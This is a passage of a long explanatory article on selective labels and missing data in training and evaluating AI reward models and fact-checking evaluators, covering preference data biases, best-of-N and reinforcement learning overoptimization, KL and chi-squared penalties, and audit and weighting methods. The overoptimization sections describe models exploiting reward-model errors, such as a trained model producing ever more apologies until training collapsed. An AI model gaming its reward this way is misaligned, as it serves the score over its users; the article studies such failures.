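The left side is the probability that the person picks a. On the right, r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, r(x, b) is the score of answer b, and exp raises e (about 2.718) to the given power. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If a scores one point higher than b, it is 73%, and if a scores three points higher, it is 95%.

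Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the data can't show how two kinds of answer compare unless some comparisons link them. Suppose people compared refusals only with other refusals, and attempts to help only with other attempts. The scores would fit their choices equally well if every refusal's score were ten points higher. The reward model would still rank refusals against attempts, but that ranking would depend on how the network generalizes, not on anyone's judgment.

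The formula also assigns no probability to ties, because the probabilities of the two choices add up to 1. Developers who let people choose "tie" must drop those pairs, treat them as half a win for each answer, or change the formula.

### Where selection enters preference data

Someone has to choose the prompts in a preference dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in four general-purpose preference datasets. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2% to 6% each. Developers mainly use these datasets to train chatbots directly, without a separate reward model, but the same data could train one.

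A small share of editing prompts gives a reward model less to learn from but doesn't by itself bias it, just as checking few bloggers need not bias a classifier. In three of the four datasets, more than three quarters of the prompts were also rated good or excellent, which Djuhera and colleagues attribute to filtering. A reward model that uses these datasets will have been trained on few of the vague requests that chatbot users also send.

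The choice of answers to compare matters too. PRISM, a preference dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their main example, covers answers from 21 language models. In one pair, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned its last update and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. If better answers are usually also longer and more cautious, a reward model can't easily learn which of these qualities people wanted.

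Developers may then remove pairs that look wrong. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers with a separate reward model and found that its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs in the general-purpose datasets. They built a dataset, UltraMix, from pairs that met several criteria, including scores consistent with the recorded preference. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the source datasets, but models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

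Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, where a disagreement may well reveal a wrong label. In matters of taste, the same filter could remove labels from people whose preferences the separate reward model had failed to learn. If people choose the shorter answer in 60 of 100 pairs but the reward model always scores the longer one higher, removing the disagreements leaves only the 40 pairs in which people chose the longer answer. The removed labels are then missing not at random, as they are when a desk publishes only the falsehoods it finds.

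It also matters who gives the feedback. PRISM collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries and recorded details about them, so researchers can check whether groups disagree. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset uses feedback from an AI system. The standard formula assumes that everyone has the same preferences, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between people can produce scores that suit the target population poorly.

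Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which helped produce DeepSeek-R1, trains a model only on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems and code. This avoids errors in a learned reward model but leaves out tasks a program can't check, such as advising someone on a difficult letter to a relative. Fact-checkers make a similar choice when they skip claims they can't check. Even in math, checking the final answer doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear.

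### A political lean from nonpolitical facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then tested them on political statements. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to elicit false answers
- FEVER, which has claims based on Wikipedia
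- SciQ, which has science questions
- 4,000 simple true and false statements that language models had generated

For each dataset, the team trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the training five times with different splits of the data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

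The left-leaning statements received a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The gap usually grew with model size. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher.

The choice of training statements may have taught the models a political lean. The team found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset, and removed it before training. They also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated statements, so wording may explain the result there, but it didn't reproduce the pattern on the other three datasets.

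These checks can't exclude subtler effects. A model trained on science questions may learn to favor statements that fit the scientific consensus, which could raise its scores for left-leaning statements about climate change. But the models trained on facts leaned left most strongly on labor unions, and favored right-leaning statements about taxes and the death penalty. The selection of science questions and Wikipedia claims doesn't obviously explain that pattern.

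The base model is another possible source of these gaps. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma models with others built on Meta's Llama models. In one case, the same developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models under matched conditions and found that the difference recurred and was hard to remove with more preference data.

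Two reward models can therefore fill the same gap differently, depending on what their base models learned. This could explain why the larger Pythia models leaned further left after training on the same facts. But a larger model may also learn more from those facts, and the differences between Gemma and Llama concerned values such as achievement and friendship, not political parties. Fulay and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, which found that models tended to lean further right before fine-tuning than afterward. Training several families of base models on the same facts would help separate these explanations.

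The lean could also come from the political test itself. The team told GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the two statements in each pair in style and length, and they checked the results, but the statements could still differ in accuracy. If the left-leaning statement is more accurate, a reward model that measures truth should score it higher. Only the part of the lean that accuracy doesn't justify is an error, and the study didn't measure how large that part is.

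The base model and the test seem more likely explanations than the choice of statements, at least outside the generated dataset. Whatever the cause, the study shows that a reward model can score a subject consistently in one direction even though its training data hardly covered that subject. A test on held-out science questions would not have revealed this.

### Jargon, lists and vagueness

The role of the training data is easier to see in a study of writing style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reward models overvalue length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of the feature, then rewrote the result to take it out again, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair.

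The reward models tended to choose answers with the five features, while people mildly disliked them. The average correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Across reward models and language models used as judges, the model's choice differed from the majority of people's in 39.4% of cases.

Four of the models were reward models trained on the same preference dataset, so the team examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

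People favored lists in both the training data and the rewritten pairs, and the reward models' choices conflicted with theirs only about 15% of the time. People were less favorable to jargon in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, whereas the rewriting added jargon without adding knowledge. If the training data contain few pairs that separate jargon from expertise, a reward model can learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality, much as the news classifier treated Brad Pitt's name as a sign of falsehood.

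Even so, a 54.4% preference is slight, while the reward models' choices conflicted with people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. The training data can explain the direction of this error but not its size. It explains even less for length, flattery and vagueness, where the preferences in the data were about as closely related to each feature as people's choices in the experiment were. The gap between models and people on these features must have another cause.

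Bharadwaj and colleagues also took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The average rate at which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery. The large improvement for jargon fits the idea that the original data lacked the right comparisons, but doesn't prove it, because new examples that penalize a feature can offset a bias from any source.

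The people who judged the jargon, list, length and flattery pairs all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had passed a screening test for AI tasks. Other users might have different tastes, so the −0.12 may not reflect their preferences.

### Why training makes a gap worse

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers are ordinary, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores each one at its true quality. The other 1% are worthless answers of an odd kind that nobody labeled, and the reward model scores each of them 1.5.

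This reward model would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly on an ordinary test, and its scores would be only 0.015 too high on average. But the program will pick an odd answer more often as the number of answers it can choose from grows.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking an odd answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.82 |
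| 100 | 63% | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.01 |

At first, selection mostly picks better ordinary answers, so true quality rises. Later, it mostly picks answers that the reward model overrates. Making the odd answers rarer would further improve the reward model's test score but only delay the collapse in true quality. Even a very low average error can't guarantee a good result if training can lead the model to the answers where the errors occur.

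Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the chatbot itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With both methods, optimizing against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower scores from the stronger one.

The overrated answers can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model being trained against it produced more and more of them until the training collapsed. Other reported examples include repetitive or far too long answers.

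### When a penalty for drifting helps

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing the trained model for moving away from the model it started as. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model that best balances score and penalty has a simple form:

new probability of a = starting probability of a × exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z

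Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it started and the less the scores change it.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example in which this penalty works badly. In a version with ten comparisons, a starting model can give four answers:

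| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 |

People compare ten random pairs of the model's answers. There is a 12% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of them. In that case, the comparisons fit two theories equally well, one in which B is excellent and C is worthless, and one in which the reverse is true. The table shows what happens if the reward model learns the wrong one.

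The starting model's average true quality is 0.30. The next table compares the usual penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when the model shifts toward rare answers.

| Strength β | KL: share of answers that are C | KL: true quality | Chi-squared: share of answers that are C | Chi-squared: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.33 | 12% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.31 | 17% | 0.42 |
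| 0.2 | 53% | 0.22 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.03 | 32% | 0.34 |

With a weak KL penalty, the trained model nearly always gives the worthless answer. A stronger KL penalty prevents this, but true quality never exceeds 0.34 at any strength. The chi-squared penalty does better because it lets the model move toward A, which people had compared, while limiting how far it moves toward C.

The KL penalty is weak because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. If a model learns to always give an answer it used to give 1% of the time, the penalty is 4.6β. If it used to give that answer once in a million times, the penalty is only 13.8β, although people are 10,000 times less likely to have labeled it.

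Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a reward model's error can grow during training. Up to a constant, the average error on the trained model's answers is no more than

ε × √C

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting model's answers. To calculate C, we divide each answer's new probability by its starting probability and average the result over the trained model's answers. A model that always gives what used to be a 1% answer has a C of 100, so the error can grow tenfold. For a one-in-a-million answer it can grow a thousandfold. The chi-squared penalty keeps C small, so it directly restrains the quantity that matters.

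*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that if scores and true quality are positively correlated over the starting model's behavior, a suitable chi-squared penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true quality. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In the four-answer example, the correlation is 0.41 despite the mistake about B and C, because the reward model is right about A and D. In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and chatbot training, the chi-squared penalty often gave better results than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of strength.

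Whether a KL penalty helps also depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with a pessimistic one, designed not to overrate answers unlike those in its data. The penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary model but worsened them with the pessimistic one, because it ruled out good answers that the pessimistic model's scores alone would have allowed.

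No penalty can supply the missing labels. In the four-answer example, nobody compared B with anything, so no method could have learned that it was the best answer. Penalties also offer little protection when the reward model is wrong about common answers. If the starting model already uses a lot of jargon, training can make it use somewhat more without moving it far from where it started. The correlation in the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues is an average over all the starting model's behavior, so it can be positive overall even when the scores are misleading for a particular language or group of users.

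### Learning from Community Notes

X's Community Notes program produces another kind of training signal. Volunteers choose which posts to annotate, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback, which uses these ratings to train language models to write notes.

X's AI note writer already uses the ratings to judge its drafts. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), four filters remove drafts that are unlikely to earn a "helpful" rating. One filter is a customized version of the language model Grok. Its prompt contains the post, the draft note, 100 recent notes that raters found helpful, and 100 that they found unhelpful or that the system deleted because of their ratings.

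These examples all come from notes that the AI writer submitted earlier. If the filter wrongly rejects a certain kind of note, raters never see it, so no favorable rating can enter the prompt and correct the mistake. This is the selective labels problem again, with the filter in the bail judge's role. Ratings of similar notes written by humans could reveal the error, but the filter's examples don't include them.

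The volunteers' ratings are selective too. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which introduces a dataset of notes, reports that a note stays unpublished until it has at least five ratings and needs a helpfulness score above 0.40 to count as helpful. Notes with middling scores remain undecided. A developer who trained an evaluator only on decided notes would leave out notes that raters ignored or disagreed about, much as the builders of fact-checking datasets leave out inconclusive verdicts.

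An evaluator can learn very little from an unannotated post. The post may be accurate, volunteers may have missed it, or they may have written a note that never received enough ratings. The last two cases are probably more common in languages with few volunteers. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each. In 42 of them, no note had reached "helpful" status, so an evaluator trained on the ratings would have no example of a successful note in those languages.

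## How can a gap be found when the labels there are missing?

Counting Community Notes by language shows where helpful ones are lacking. Most gaps are harder to find, because nobody can count an evaluator's errors without knowing the right answers. Developers can still look for signs of a gap, and how much they can learn depends on what they have besides the labels.

### What the labels alone can't show

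In the earlier example, two worlds produce identical archives, even though fact-checkers choose claims at random in one and partly based on whether they are true in the other. It is therefore impossible to determine from the available labels alone whether the others are missing at random.

The economist Charles Manski calls the missing-at-random assumption "non-refutable" in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). Bojinov, Pillai and Rubin similarly write in *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) that observed data alone generally can't falsify the assumption.

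The existing labels still limit what the overall error rate can be. Manski finds these limits by considering the best and worst cases for the unlabeled items. Suppose curators have labeled 5% of all items, and an evaluator errs on 4% of those. The known errors make up 5% × 4% = 0.2% of all items. The overall error rate is therefore between 0.2%, if the evaluator is right about every unlabeled item, and 0.2% + 95% = 95.2%, if it is wrong about all of them.

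This range is 95 points wide because 95% of the items have no label. A larger archive would make the 4% more precise, but the range would stay just as wide if curators still labeled only one item in twenty.

An analyst can estimate a range without making untestable assumptions about the missing labels, but a single number requires such an assumption except in special cases. Horowitz and Manski (1995) made this argument about surveys in which some people don't answer. Manski later described the trade-off as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

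### Comparing labeled items with unlabeled ones

A developer who has unlabeled items can train a second model to predict which items curators choose. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with the child maltreatment hotline, using a model that predicted which referrals call workers would investigate. They could test this model in the ordinary way because the records show the workers' decision on every referral. They could then look for referrals that workers almost never investigated, and compare the workers' likely decision with the risk score from the first model, which predicted what happened to the children. If workers would confidently reject a referral that the first model scores as high-risk, either the workers or that model is wrong.

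A developer could train a model to tell claims in a fact-check archive from a random sample of a platform's posts. The model's scores would depend on the ratio of claims to posts in the training data, but they would still rank kinds of posts by how likely fact-checkers were to choose them. The developer could then read the lowest-ranked posts, which would probably include some like the one about fluoride.

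A selection model can find where labels are rare, but not where curators favored items with a particular label. In the earlier example with invented numbers, fact-checkers labeled 8 of the 8,000 claims by obscure speakers (0.1%) and 210 of the 2,000 claims by prominent ones (10.5%). A selection model would show that labels for obscure speakers are scarce. It would not show that fact-checkers chose prominent speakers' false claims more often than their true ones. Of the prominent speakers' labeled claims, 57% were false, compared with 10% of all their claims.

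Format can also distort the model's estimates of selection probability. If fact-checkers restate claims in tidy sentences, the model may separate those claims from raw posts by their punctuation. A low selection probability means only that nobody has tested the evaluator on those items, and it may still judge them correctly.

Unlabeled items can also help estimate what the missing labels would show. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) considers a company whose customers rate some of their conversations with its staff. The company has transcripts of all the conversations, so a language model can read each one and guess how satisfied the customer was. The guesses may be poor or biased, because the method only requires that, among customers with the same true opinion and the same recorded properties, they don't depend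 on whether the customer left a rating.

A simple version for claims works as follows. Suppose a language model flags 80% of the false claims in an archive, 20% of the true ones, and 26% of all posts on a platform. If the first two rates also hold for unchecked posts, the share of posts that are false, f, must satisfy

0.8 × f + 0.2 × (1 − f) = 0.26

so f is 10%. With more than two possible labels, or less informative guesses, the answer may be a range instead. In experiments built on real customer-service dialogues, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong obtained ranges about 89% narrower than those without the language model. On a five-point scale with half the ratings missing, the worst-case range for the average is 2 points wide, so a reduction of that size would leave about 0.2.

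The team found that the guesses were of little use in predicting who would leave a rating once the rating itself was known, as the method requires. This requirement seems less likely to hold in fact-checking, because a language model may flag a sensational claim for the same reason that an editor chooses it. False claims in the archive would then be easier to flag than other false claims. Suppose that 10% of all posts are false and that, across all posts, the model flags 50% of false ones and 10% of true ones. It will flag 14% of posts, and the equation above will put the share of false posts at minus 10%. That impossible answer reveals that the requirement was not met, but a milder violation would produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

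### Comparing curators

A developer who has verdicts from two fact-checking desks can train an evaluator on one desk's archive and test it on the other's. Snopes and PolitiFact, for example, check few of the same claims and rarely contradict each other. If an evaluator trained on one did much worse on the other, the cause would probably be the desks' different choices of claims, provided the developer had matched their rating scales. The developer should also score true and false claims separately, because Snopes publishes a larger share of true verdicts. This comparison can't reveal errors on claims that both desks skip.

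Two archives also allow a partial test of whether labels are missing at random. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) prove that a version of this assumption, which applies to whole variables, is testable when at least two variables have gaps. Here the two variables can be the verdicts of two desks, A and B. If labels are missing at random, A's verdicts on similar claims should not depend on whether B also checked them. If A rated false 70% of the claims B also checked but only 40% of the similar claims B skipped, the assumption is wrong.

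Mohan and Pearl stress that data can refute the assumption but never verify it. For example, if both desks published only their "false" verdicts, every verdict in both archives would be the same, and the archives would pass the test even though the labels were missing not at random.

Curators who differ in strictness can provide another kind of evidence. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduces contraction, a method that uses lenient bail judges' records to compare an algorithm with stricter judges. The paper also applies the method to health care and insurance data. A newsroom could similarly use differences in strictness among its editors to look for a blind spot.

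Suppose a desk randomly divides claims between two editors. The strict editor checks 10% of her claims. The lenient editor checks 30% of his, including every kind of claim that she would check. An evaluator is wrong about 5% of the claims she checks and 10% of those he checks, so its known errors make up 0.5% of her caseload and 3% of his. Because random assignment makes the caseloads similar, the 2.5-point difference must come from the extra 20% of claims that only he would check. The evaluator is therefore wrong about 12.5% of those claims (2.5 / 20), compared with 5% of the claims that both editors would check.

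This is a warning that the evaluator may also do badly on the 70% of claims that neither editor would check, but it doesn't measure the error there. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) examines when such a comparison can determine the overall error rate. It treats the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which affects whether an item gets a label but is unrelated to what the label would be.

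In the example, the overall error rate would be exactly 12.5% if the claims that the lenient editor adds were typical of all claims. Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, and derive a range for cases where those assumptions fail. Without such an assumption, the error rate in the example could be anywhere from 3% to 73%.

Real fact-checking desks don't receive claims at random. They work in different countries and languages or cover different subjects, so an evaluator may do worse on one desk's claims because that desk encountered harder claims. The comparison is more promising within a single newsroom that rotates its editors, if it keeps a record of the claims those editors rejected.

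Capture–recapture can roughly estimate how many claims all the desks missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. If they mark 100 fish in a lake, catch another 100 later, and find marks on 10 of them, they estimate that the lake contains 1,000 fish. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of fish in both.

Lee and colleagues compared 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact and found 749 matches. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the number of matches gives an estimate of about 166,000 claims in all, of which the two sites covered 21,600. But the estimate assumes that each site chooses claims independently of the other and is equally likely to choose any claim.

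The method undercounts when desks share criteria. Suppose there are 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them eye-catching. Each of two desks checks 30% of the eye-catching claims and 1% of the rest, choosing independently within each group. Each desk will check 390 claims, and they will have about 91 in common. The formula estimates about 1,700 claims instead of 10,000, because both desks favor eye-catching claims and so overlap more than it assumes.

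Specialization has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Snopes investigates rumors and PolitiFact often covers politicians, so they overlap less. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 166,000. Capture–recapture also doesn't count claims that no fact-checking desk would ever choose, and it doesn't measure how an evaluator would do on the claims it does count.

### Editing an item to see whether its score moves

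A developer can also create test items. Suppose an evaluator gives a post a 30% chance of being false, and a copy with one word changed a 70% chance. If the change makes no difference to whether the post is true, at least one of the scores is unreliable, and the developer knows this without investigating the claim. The edit has to be chosen carefully, because some edits change the right answer, such as replacing Brad Pitt's name with a plumber's in a sentence about who starred in a film.

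Bharadwaj and colleagues used edits of this kind to test reward models for five features, such as jargon and flattery, but they had to choose the features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to search for features that nobody has listed.

Their method starts with two answers to the same question and a reward model that scores one higher. A language model, called the explainer, proposes features that might account for the difference. A second language model then adds a proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the first answer's score rises and the second's falls, the proposal passes. The team trained the explainer to prefer passing proposals over failing ones, so that it would make better proposals for new pairs.

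Explainers of several sizes were tested on three reward models with 300 new pairs of answers. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19% to 23% for an older method that chose from a fixed list of features. Most of the trained explainers' proposals therefore failed in at least one direction, though some may have failed because of a clumsy rewrite.

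He and colleagues then looked for biases in one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. From only 50 pairs of answers they identified six features that it seemed to overvalue:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding neighboring topics
- sounding decisive
- giving precise ranges of uncertainty

To correct these biases, they took training pairs with known human preferences, added one of the features to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model further. This raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 70.2 to 78.7 on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model is misled by such features. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain came from extra training rather than from knowing the biases.

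The search helped more clearly on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where the targeted data raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5 and ordinary data raised it only to 70.1. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of general ability fell from 63.5 to 62.2. Another reward model, which started with higher scores, gained only about one point on each bias test.

A feature that raises the score isn't necessarily a bias. For example, people may want an answer to state its uncertainty precisely, if the stated range is right. GPT-5.5 helped filter the candidate biases, so the search could miss a preference that seemed reasonable to GPT-5.5 but not to users. The explainer is also unlikely to propose a feature that none of the existing answers has, because it works from differences between them.

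Some other tools look for weaknesses by clustering a model's errors on a validation set, the labeled items that developers hold back to check the model during development. Such a tool might show that many of a classifier's errors involve crime statistics. It can't find a blind spot where the validation set has no items, because there are no errors there to cluster.

A few unrepresentative labels can be even more misleading. In the invented archive where all eight claims by obscure speakers are false, an evaluator that calls every such claim false makes no errors for the tool to cluster.

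### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to find out how an evaluator performs on unlabeled items is to label some of them. In a random audit, auditors draw a random sample of the target population, investigate every item in it, and compare the results with the evaluator's answers.

Suppose the evaluator makes no errors on 300 random items. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and lower for any higher error rate. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this upper limit. If the evaluator makes three errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

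The archive in the earlier example had labels for 5% of all items and, however large it was, could only narrow the error rate to between 0.2% and 95.2%. Three hundred labels on randomly chosen items give a much narrower range, because random selection lets the auditor estimate the error rate without a theory of how curators choose. The calculation is the same whether the platform has a hundred thousand posts or ten billion.

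Medical researchers use a similar approach when they lose contact with patients. They trace a random sample of the patients whose outcomes are missing and find out what happened to them. Mohan and Pearl call this double sampling and cite a study that estimated deaths among HIV patients in Zambia who had been lost to follow-up.

Audits also have gaps when investigators can't resolve some items. If they reach no verdict on 30 of the 300 posts, and the evaluator is right about the other 270, its error rate on the sample could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. An auditor who drops the 30 posts assumes that the evaluator does equally well on them, but posts that are hard to check may also be hard to classify.

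In some fields, the missing outcome will never exist. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines cases in which nobody could observe whether a neurological patient would have recovered. Statistical corrections can't supply the true outcome in these cases, so the study uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. These judgments allow some comparison with a model's predictions, but the experts may share the errors of the doctors who made the original decisions.

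Random audits also work poorly for rare kinds of items. If one post in a thousand is about a local water supply, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 will contain no such post. An evaluator could be wrong about every post on this subject, and its overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. To find 300 of these posts by chance, auditors would have to sample about 300,000 posts.

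The same problem arises when false claims are rare. If 1% of posts are false, a sample of 300 will contain about three false posts. An evaluator that called every post true would make only about three errors, but it would find no misinformation.

An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing a separate random sample from each group of concern, such as the posts that a selection model ranks as least likely to have been chosen. Three hundred random posts about local services would allow the same calculation for that group, and their labels could later serve as training data. But someone has to suspect a gap in a group before sampling it, so the cheaper methods are still useful to a developer who can afford an audit.

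| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Labels, and the share of items without them | The full range of possible error rates | Where in that range the true rate lies |
| Selection model | Unlabeled items with the same recorded properties | Kinds of items that curators seldom label | Selection by truth or by unrecorded factors |
| Language-model guesses about missing labels | Unlabeled items, and guesses unrelated to selection once the true label is known | A narrower range for an overall rate | Violations that still give a plausible answer |
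| Training on one curator and testing on another | Two archives with comparable labels | Dependence on one curator's choices | Items that both curators skip |
| Comparing strict and lenient curators | Comparable caseloads | Errors on items that only the lenient curator labels | Items that even the lenient curator skips |
| Capture–recapture | Archives with matched items | A rough count of items that every curator missed | Items that no curator would choose, and others when curators share criteria |
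| Editing one feature | Edits that don't change the right answer | Features that wrongly move the score | Features that nobody, and no search tool, thinks to test |
| Clustering errors | A labeled validation set | Kinds of labeled items with many errors | Any kind of item that the set lacks |
| Random audit | New labels for a random sample | The overall error rate | Errors on rare kinds of items |

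## What can be corrected with the labels already in hand?

Investigating new claims takes staff and money, so developers often try to correct an evaluator, or at least its test score, using the labels they already have. Every such method replaces the missing labels with an assumption about how curators chose claims.

### Giving rare labels more weight

The most common method is inverse-probability weighting, in which each labeled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of getting a label:

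weight of an item = 1 / P(labeled | x)

Here x is everything the dataset records about the item. If fact-checkers label one in a hundred claims of some kind, each labeled claim of that kind counts as a hundred. A developer can apply the weights when training a model or when averaging its errors on a test set.

In the earlier case where fact-checkers chose claims without regard to their truth, they labeled 60% of 2,000 claims by prominent speakers and 1% of 8,000 by obscure ones. If an evaluator is wrong about 5% of prominent speakers' claims and 20% of obscure speakers' claims, it makes 60 errors on the 1,200 labeled claims by prominent speakers and 16 on the 80 by obscure speakers, for a raw error rate of 5.9%. Each claim can be weighted by the inverse of its group's labeling rate, which is 1.67 for prominent speakers and 100 for obscure ones. The errors then count as 100 and 1,600 out of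 10,000 claims, which gives the correct rate of 17%.

The corrected figure is less precise. Its standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 80 claims by obscure speakers, compared with about 1 point for a random sample of 1,280 claims. Chang and Wiens point out that if η is the smallest selection probability, the variance of such estimates grows roughly in proportion to 1/η as η approaches zero. For example, η is close to zero when doctors test everyone with a certain symptom and almost nobody else.

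De-Arteaga and colleagues write in their 2018 paper on selective labels that the method assumes labels are missing at random and every item has some chance of getting one. Neither assumption holds in the earlier example, where fact-checkers mostly chose false claims. The next table shows what happens in that example if a developer bases the weights on the speaker's group alone.

| Speakers | Checked, false | Checked, true | Weight | Share false after weighting | True share |
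|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 120 | 90 | 9.5 | 57% | 10% |
| Obscure | 8 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

Weighting can't change the 57%, because every claim in the group gets the same weight. It also makes the overall estimate worse. Among the checked claims, 59% are false before weighting and 91% after, because weighting counts eight false claims as 8,000.

Weights that also depended on the label would fix the estimate for prominent speakers. Fact-checkers labeled 60% of those speakers' false claims and 5% of their true ones, so the weights would be 1.67 and 20. The 120 false claims would then count as 200 and the 90 true ones as 1,800, giving the correct 10%. But to calculate these weights, the developer would need to know how many false claims prominent speakers made in total, which can't be worked out from the checked claims. Even these weights would fail for obscure speakers, because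 fact-checkers labeled none of their 7,200 true claims, so there are no true claims to weight.

A developer who can't determine the right weights can still try several. Suppose editors estimate that they are between 5 and 20 times as likely to publish a verdict on a prominent speaker's false claim as on a true one. Dividing the observed odds of 120 false to 90 true by 20 and by 5 puts the share of false claims between 6% and 21%. This range is only as reliable as the editors' estimate, but it is more informative than the uncorrected share of 57%.

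Chen, Li and Mao tested weighting on records of 10,459 approved home loans that showed who had repaid on time. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on a hidden factor related to repayment, then deleted the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Models trained with weights based on the recorded features were about as accurate as models trained with no correction. We would expect this when the hidden factor matters, because the weights can't account for it.

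### Adding a guess about the missing labels

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a second model that guesses the missing values. Chang and Wiens cite work by James Robins and others from 1994 as a source for the approach. A standard version is

estimate = average over all items of [ m(x) + D × (Y − m(x)) / p(x) ]

where m(x) is the guess, p(x) is the estimated selection probability, and D is 1 for labeled items and 0 for the rest. Y is the true value, which the developer knows only for labeled items. To estimate an error rate, Y is 1 when the evaluator is wrong and 0 when it is right. Unlabeled items contribute only the guess. Labeled items also show how far off the guesses are, and the formula scales up that difference to cover the unlabeled items.

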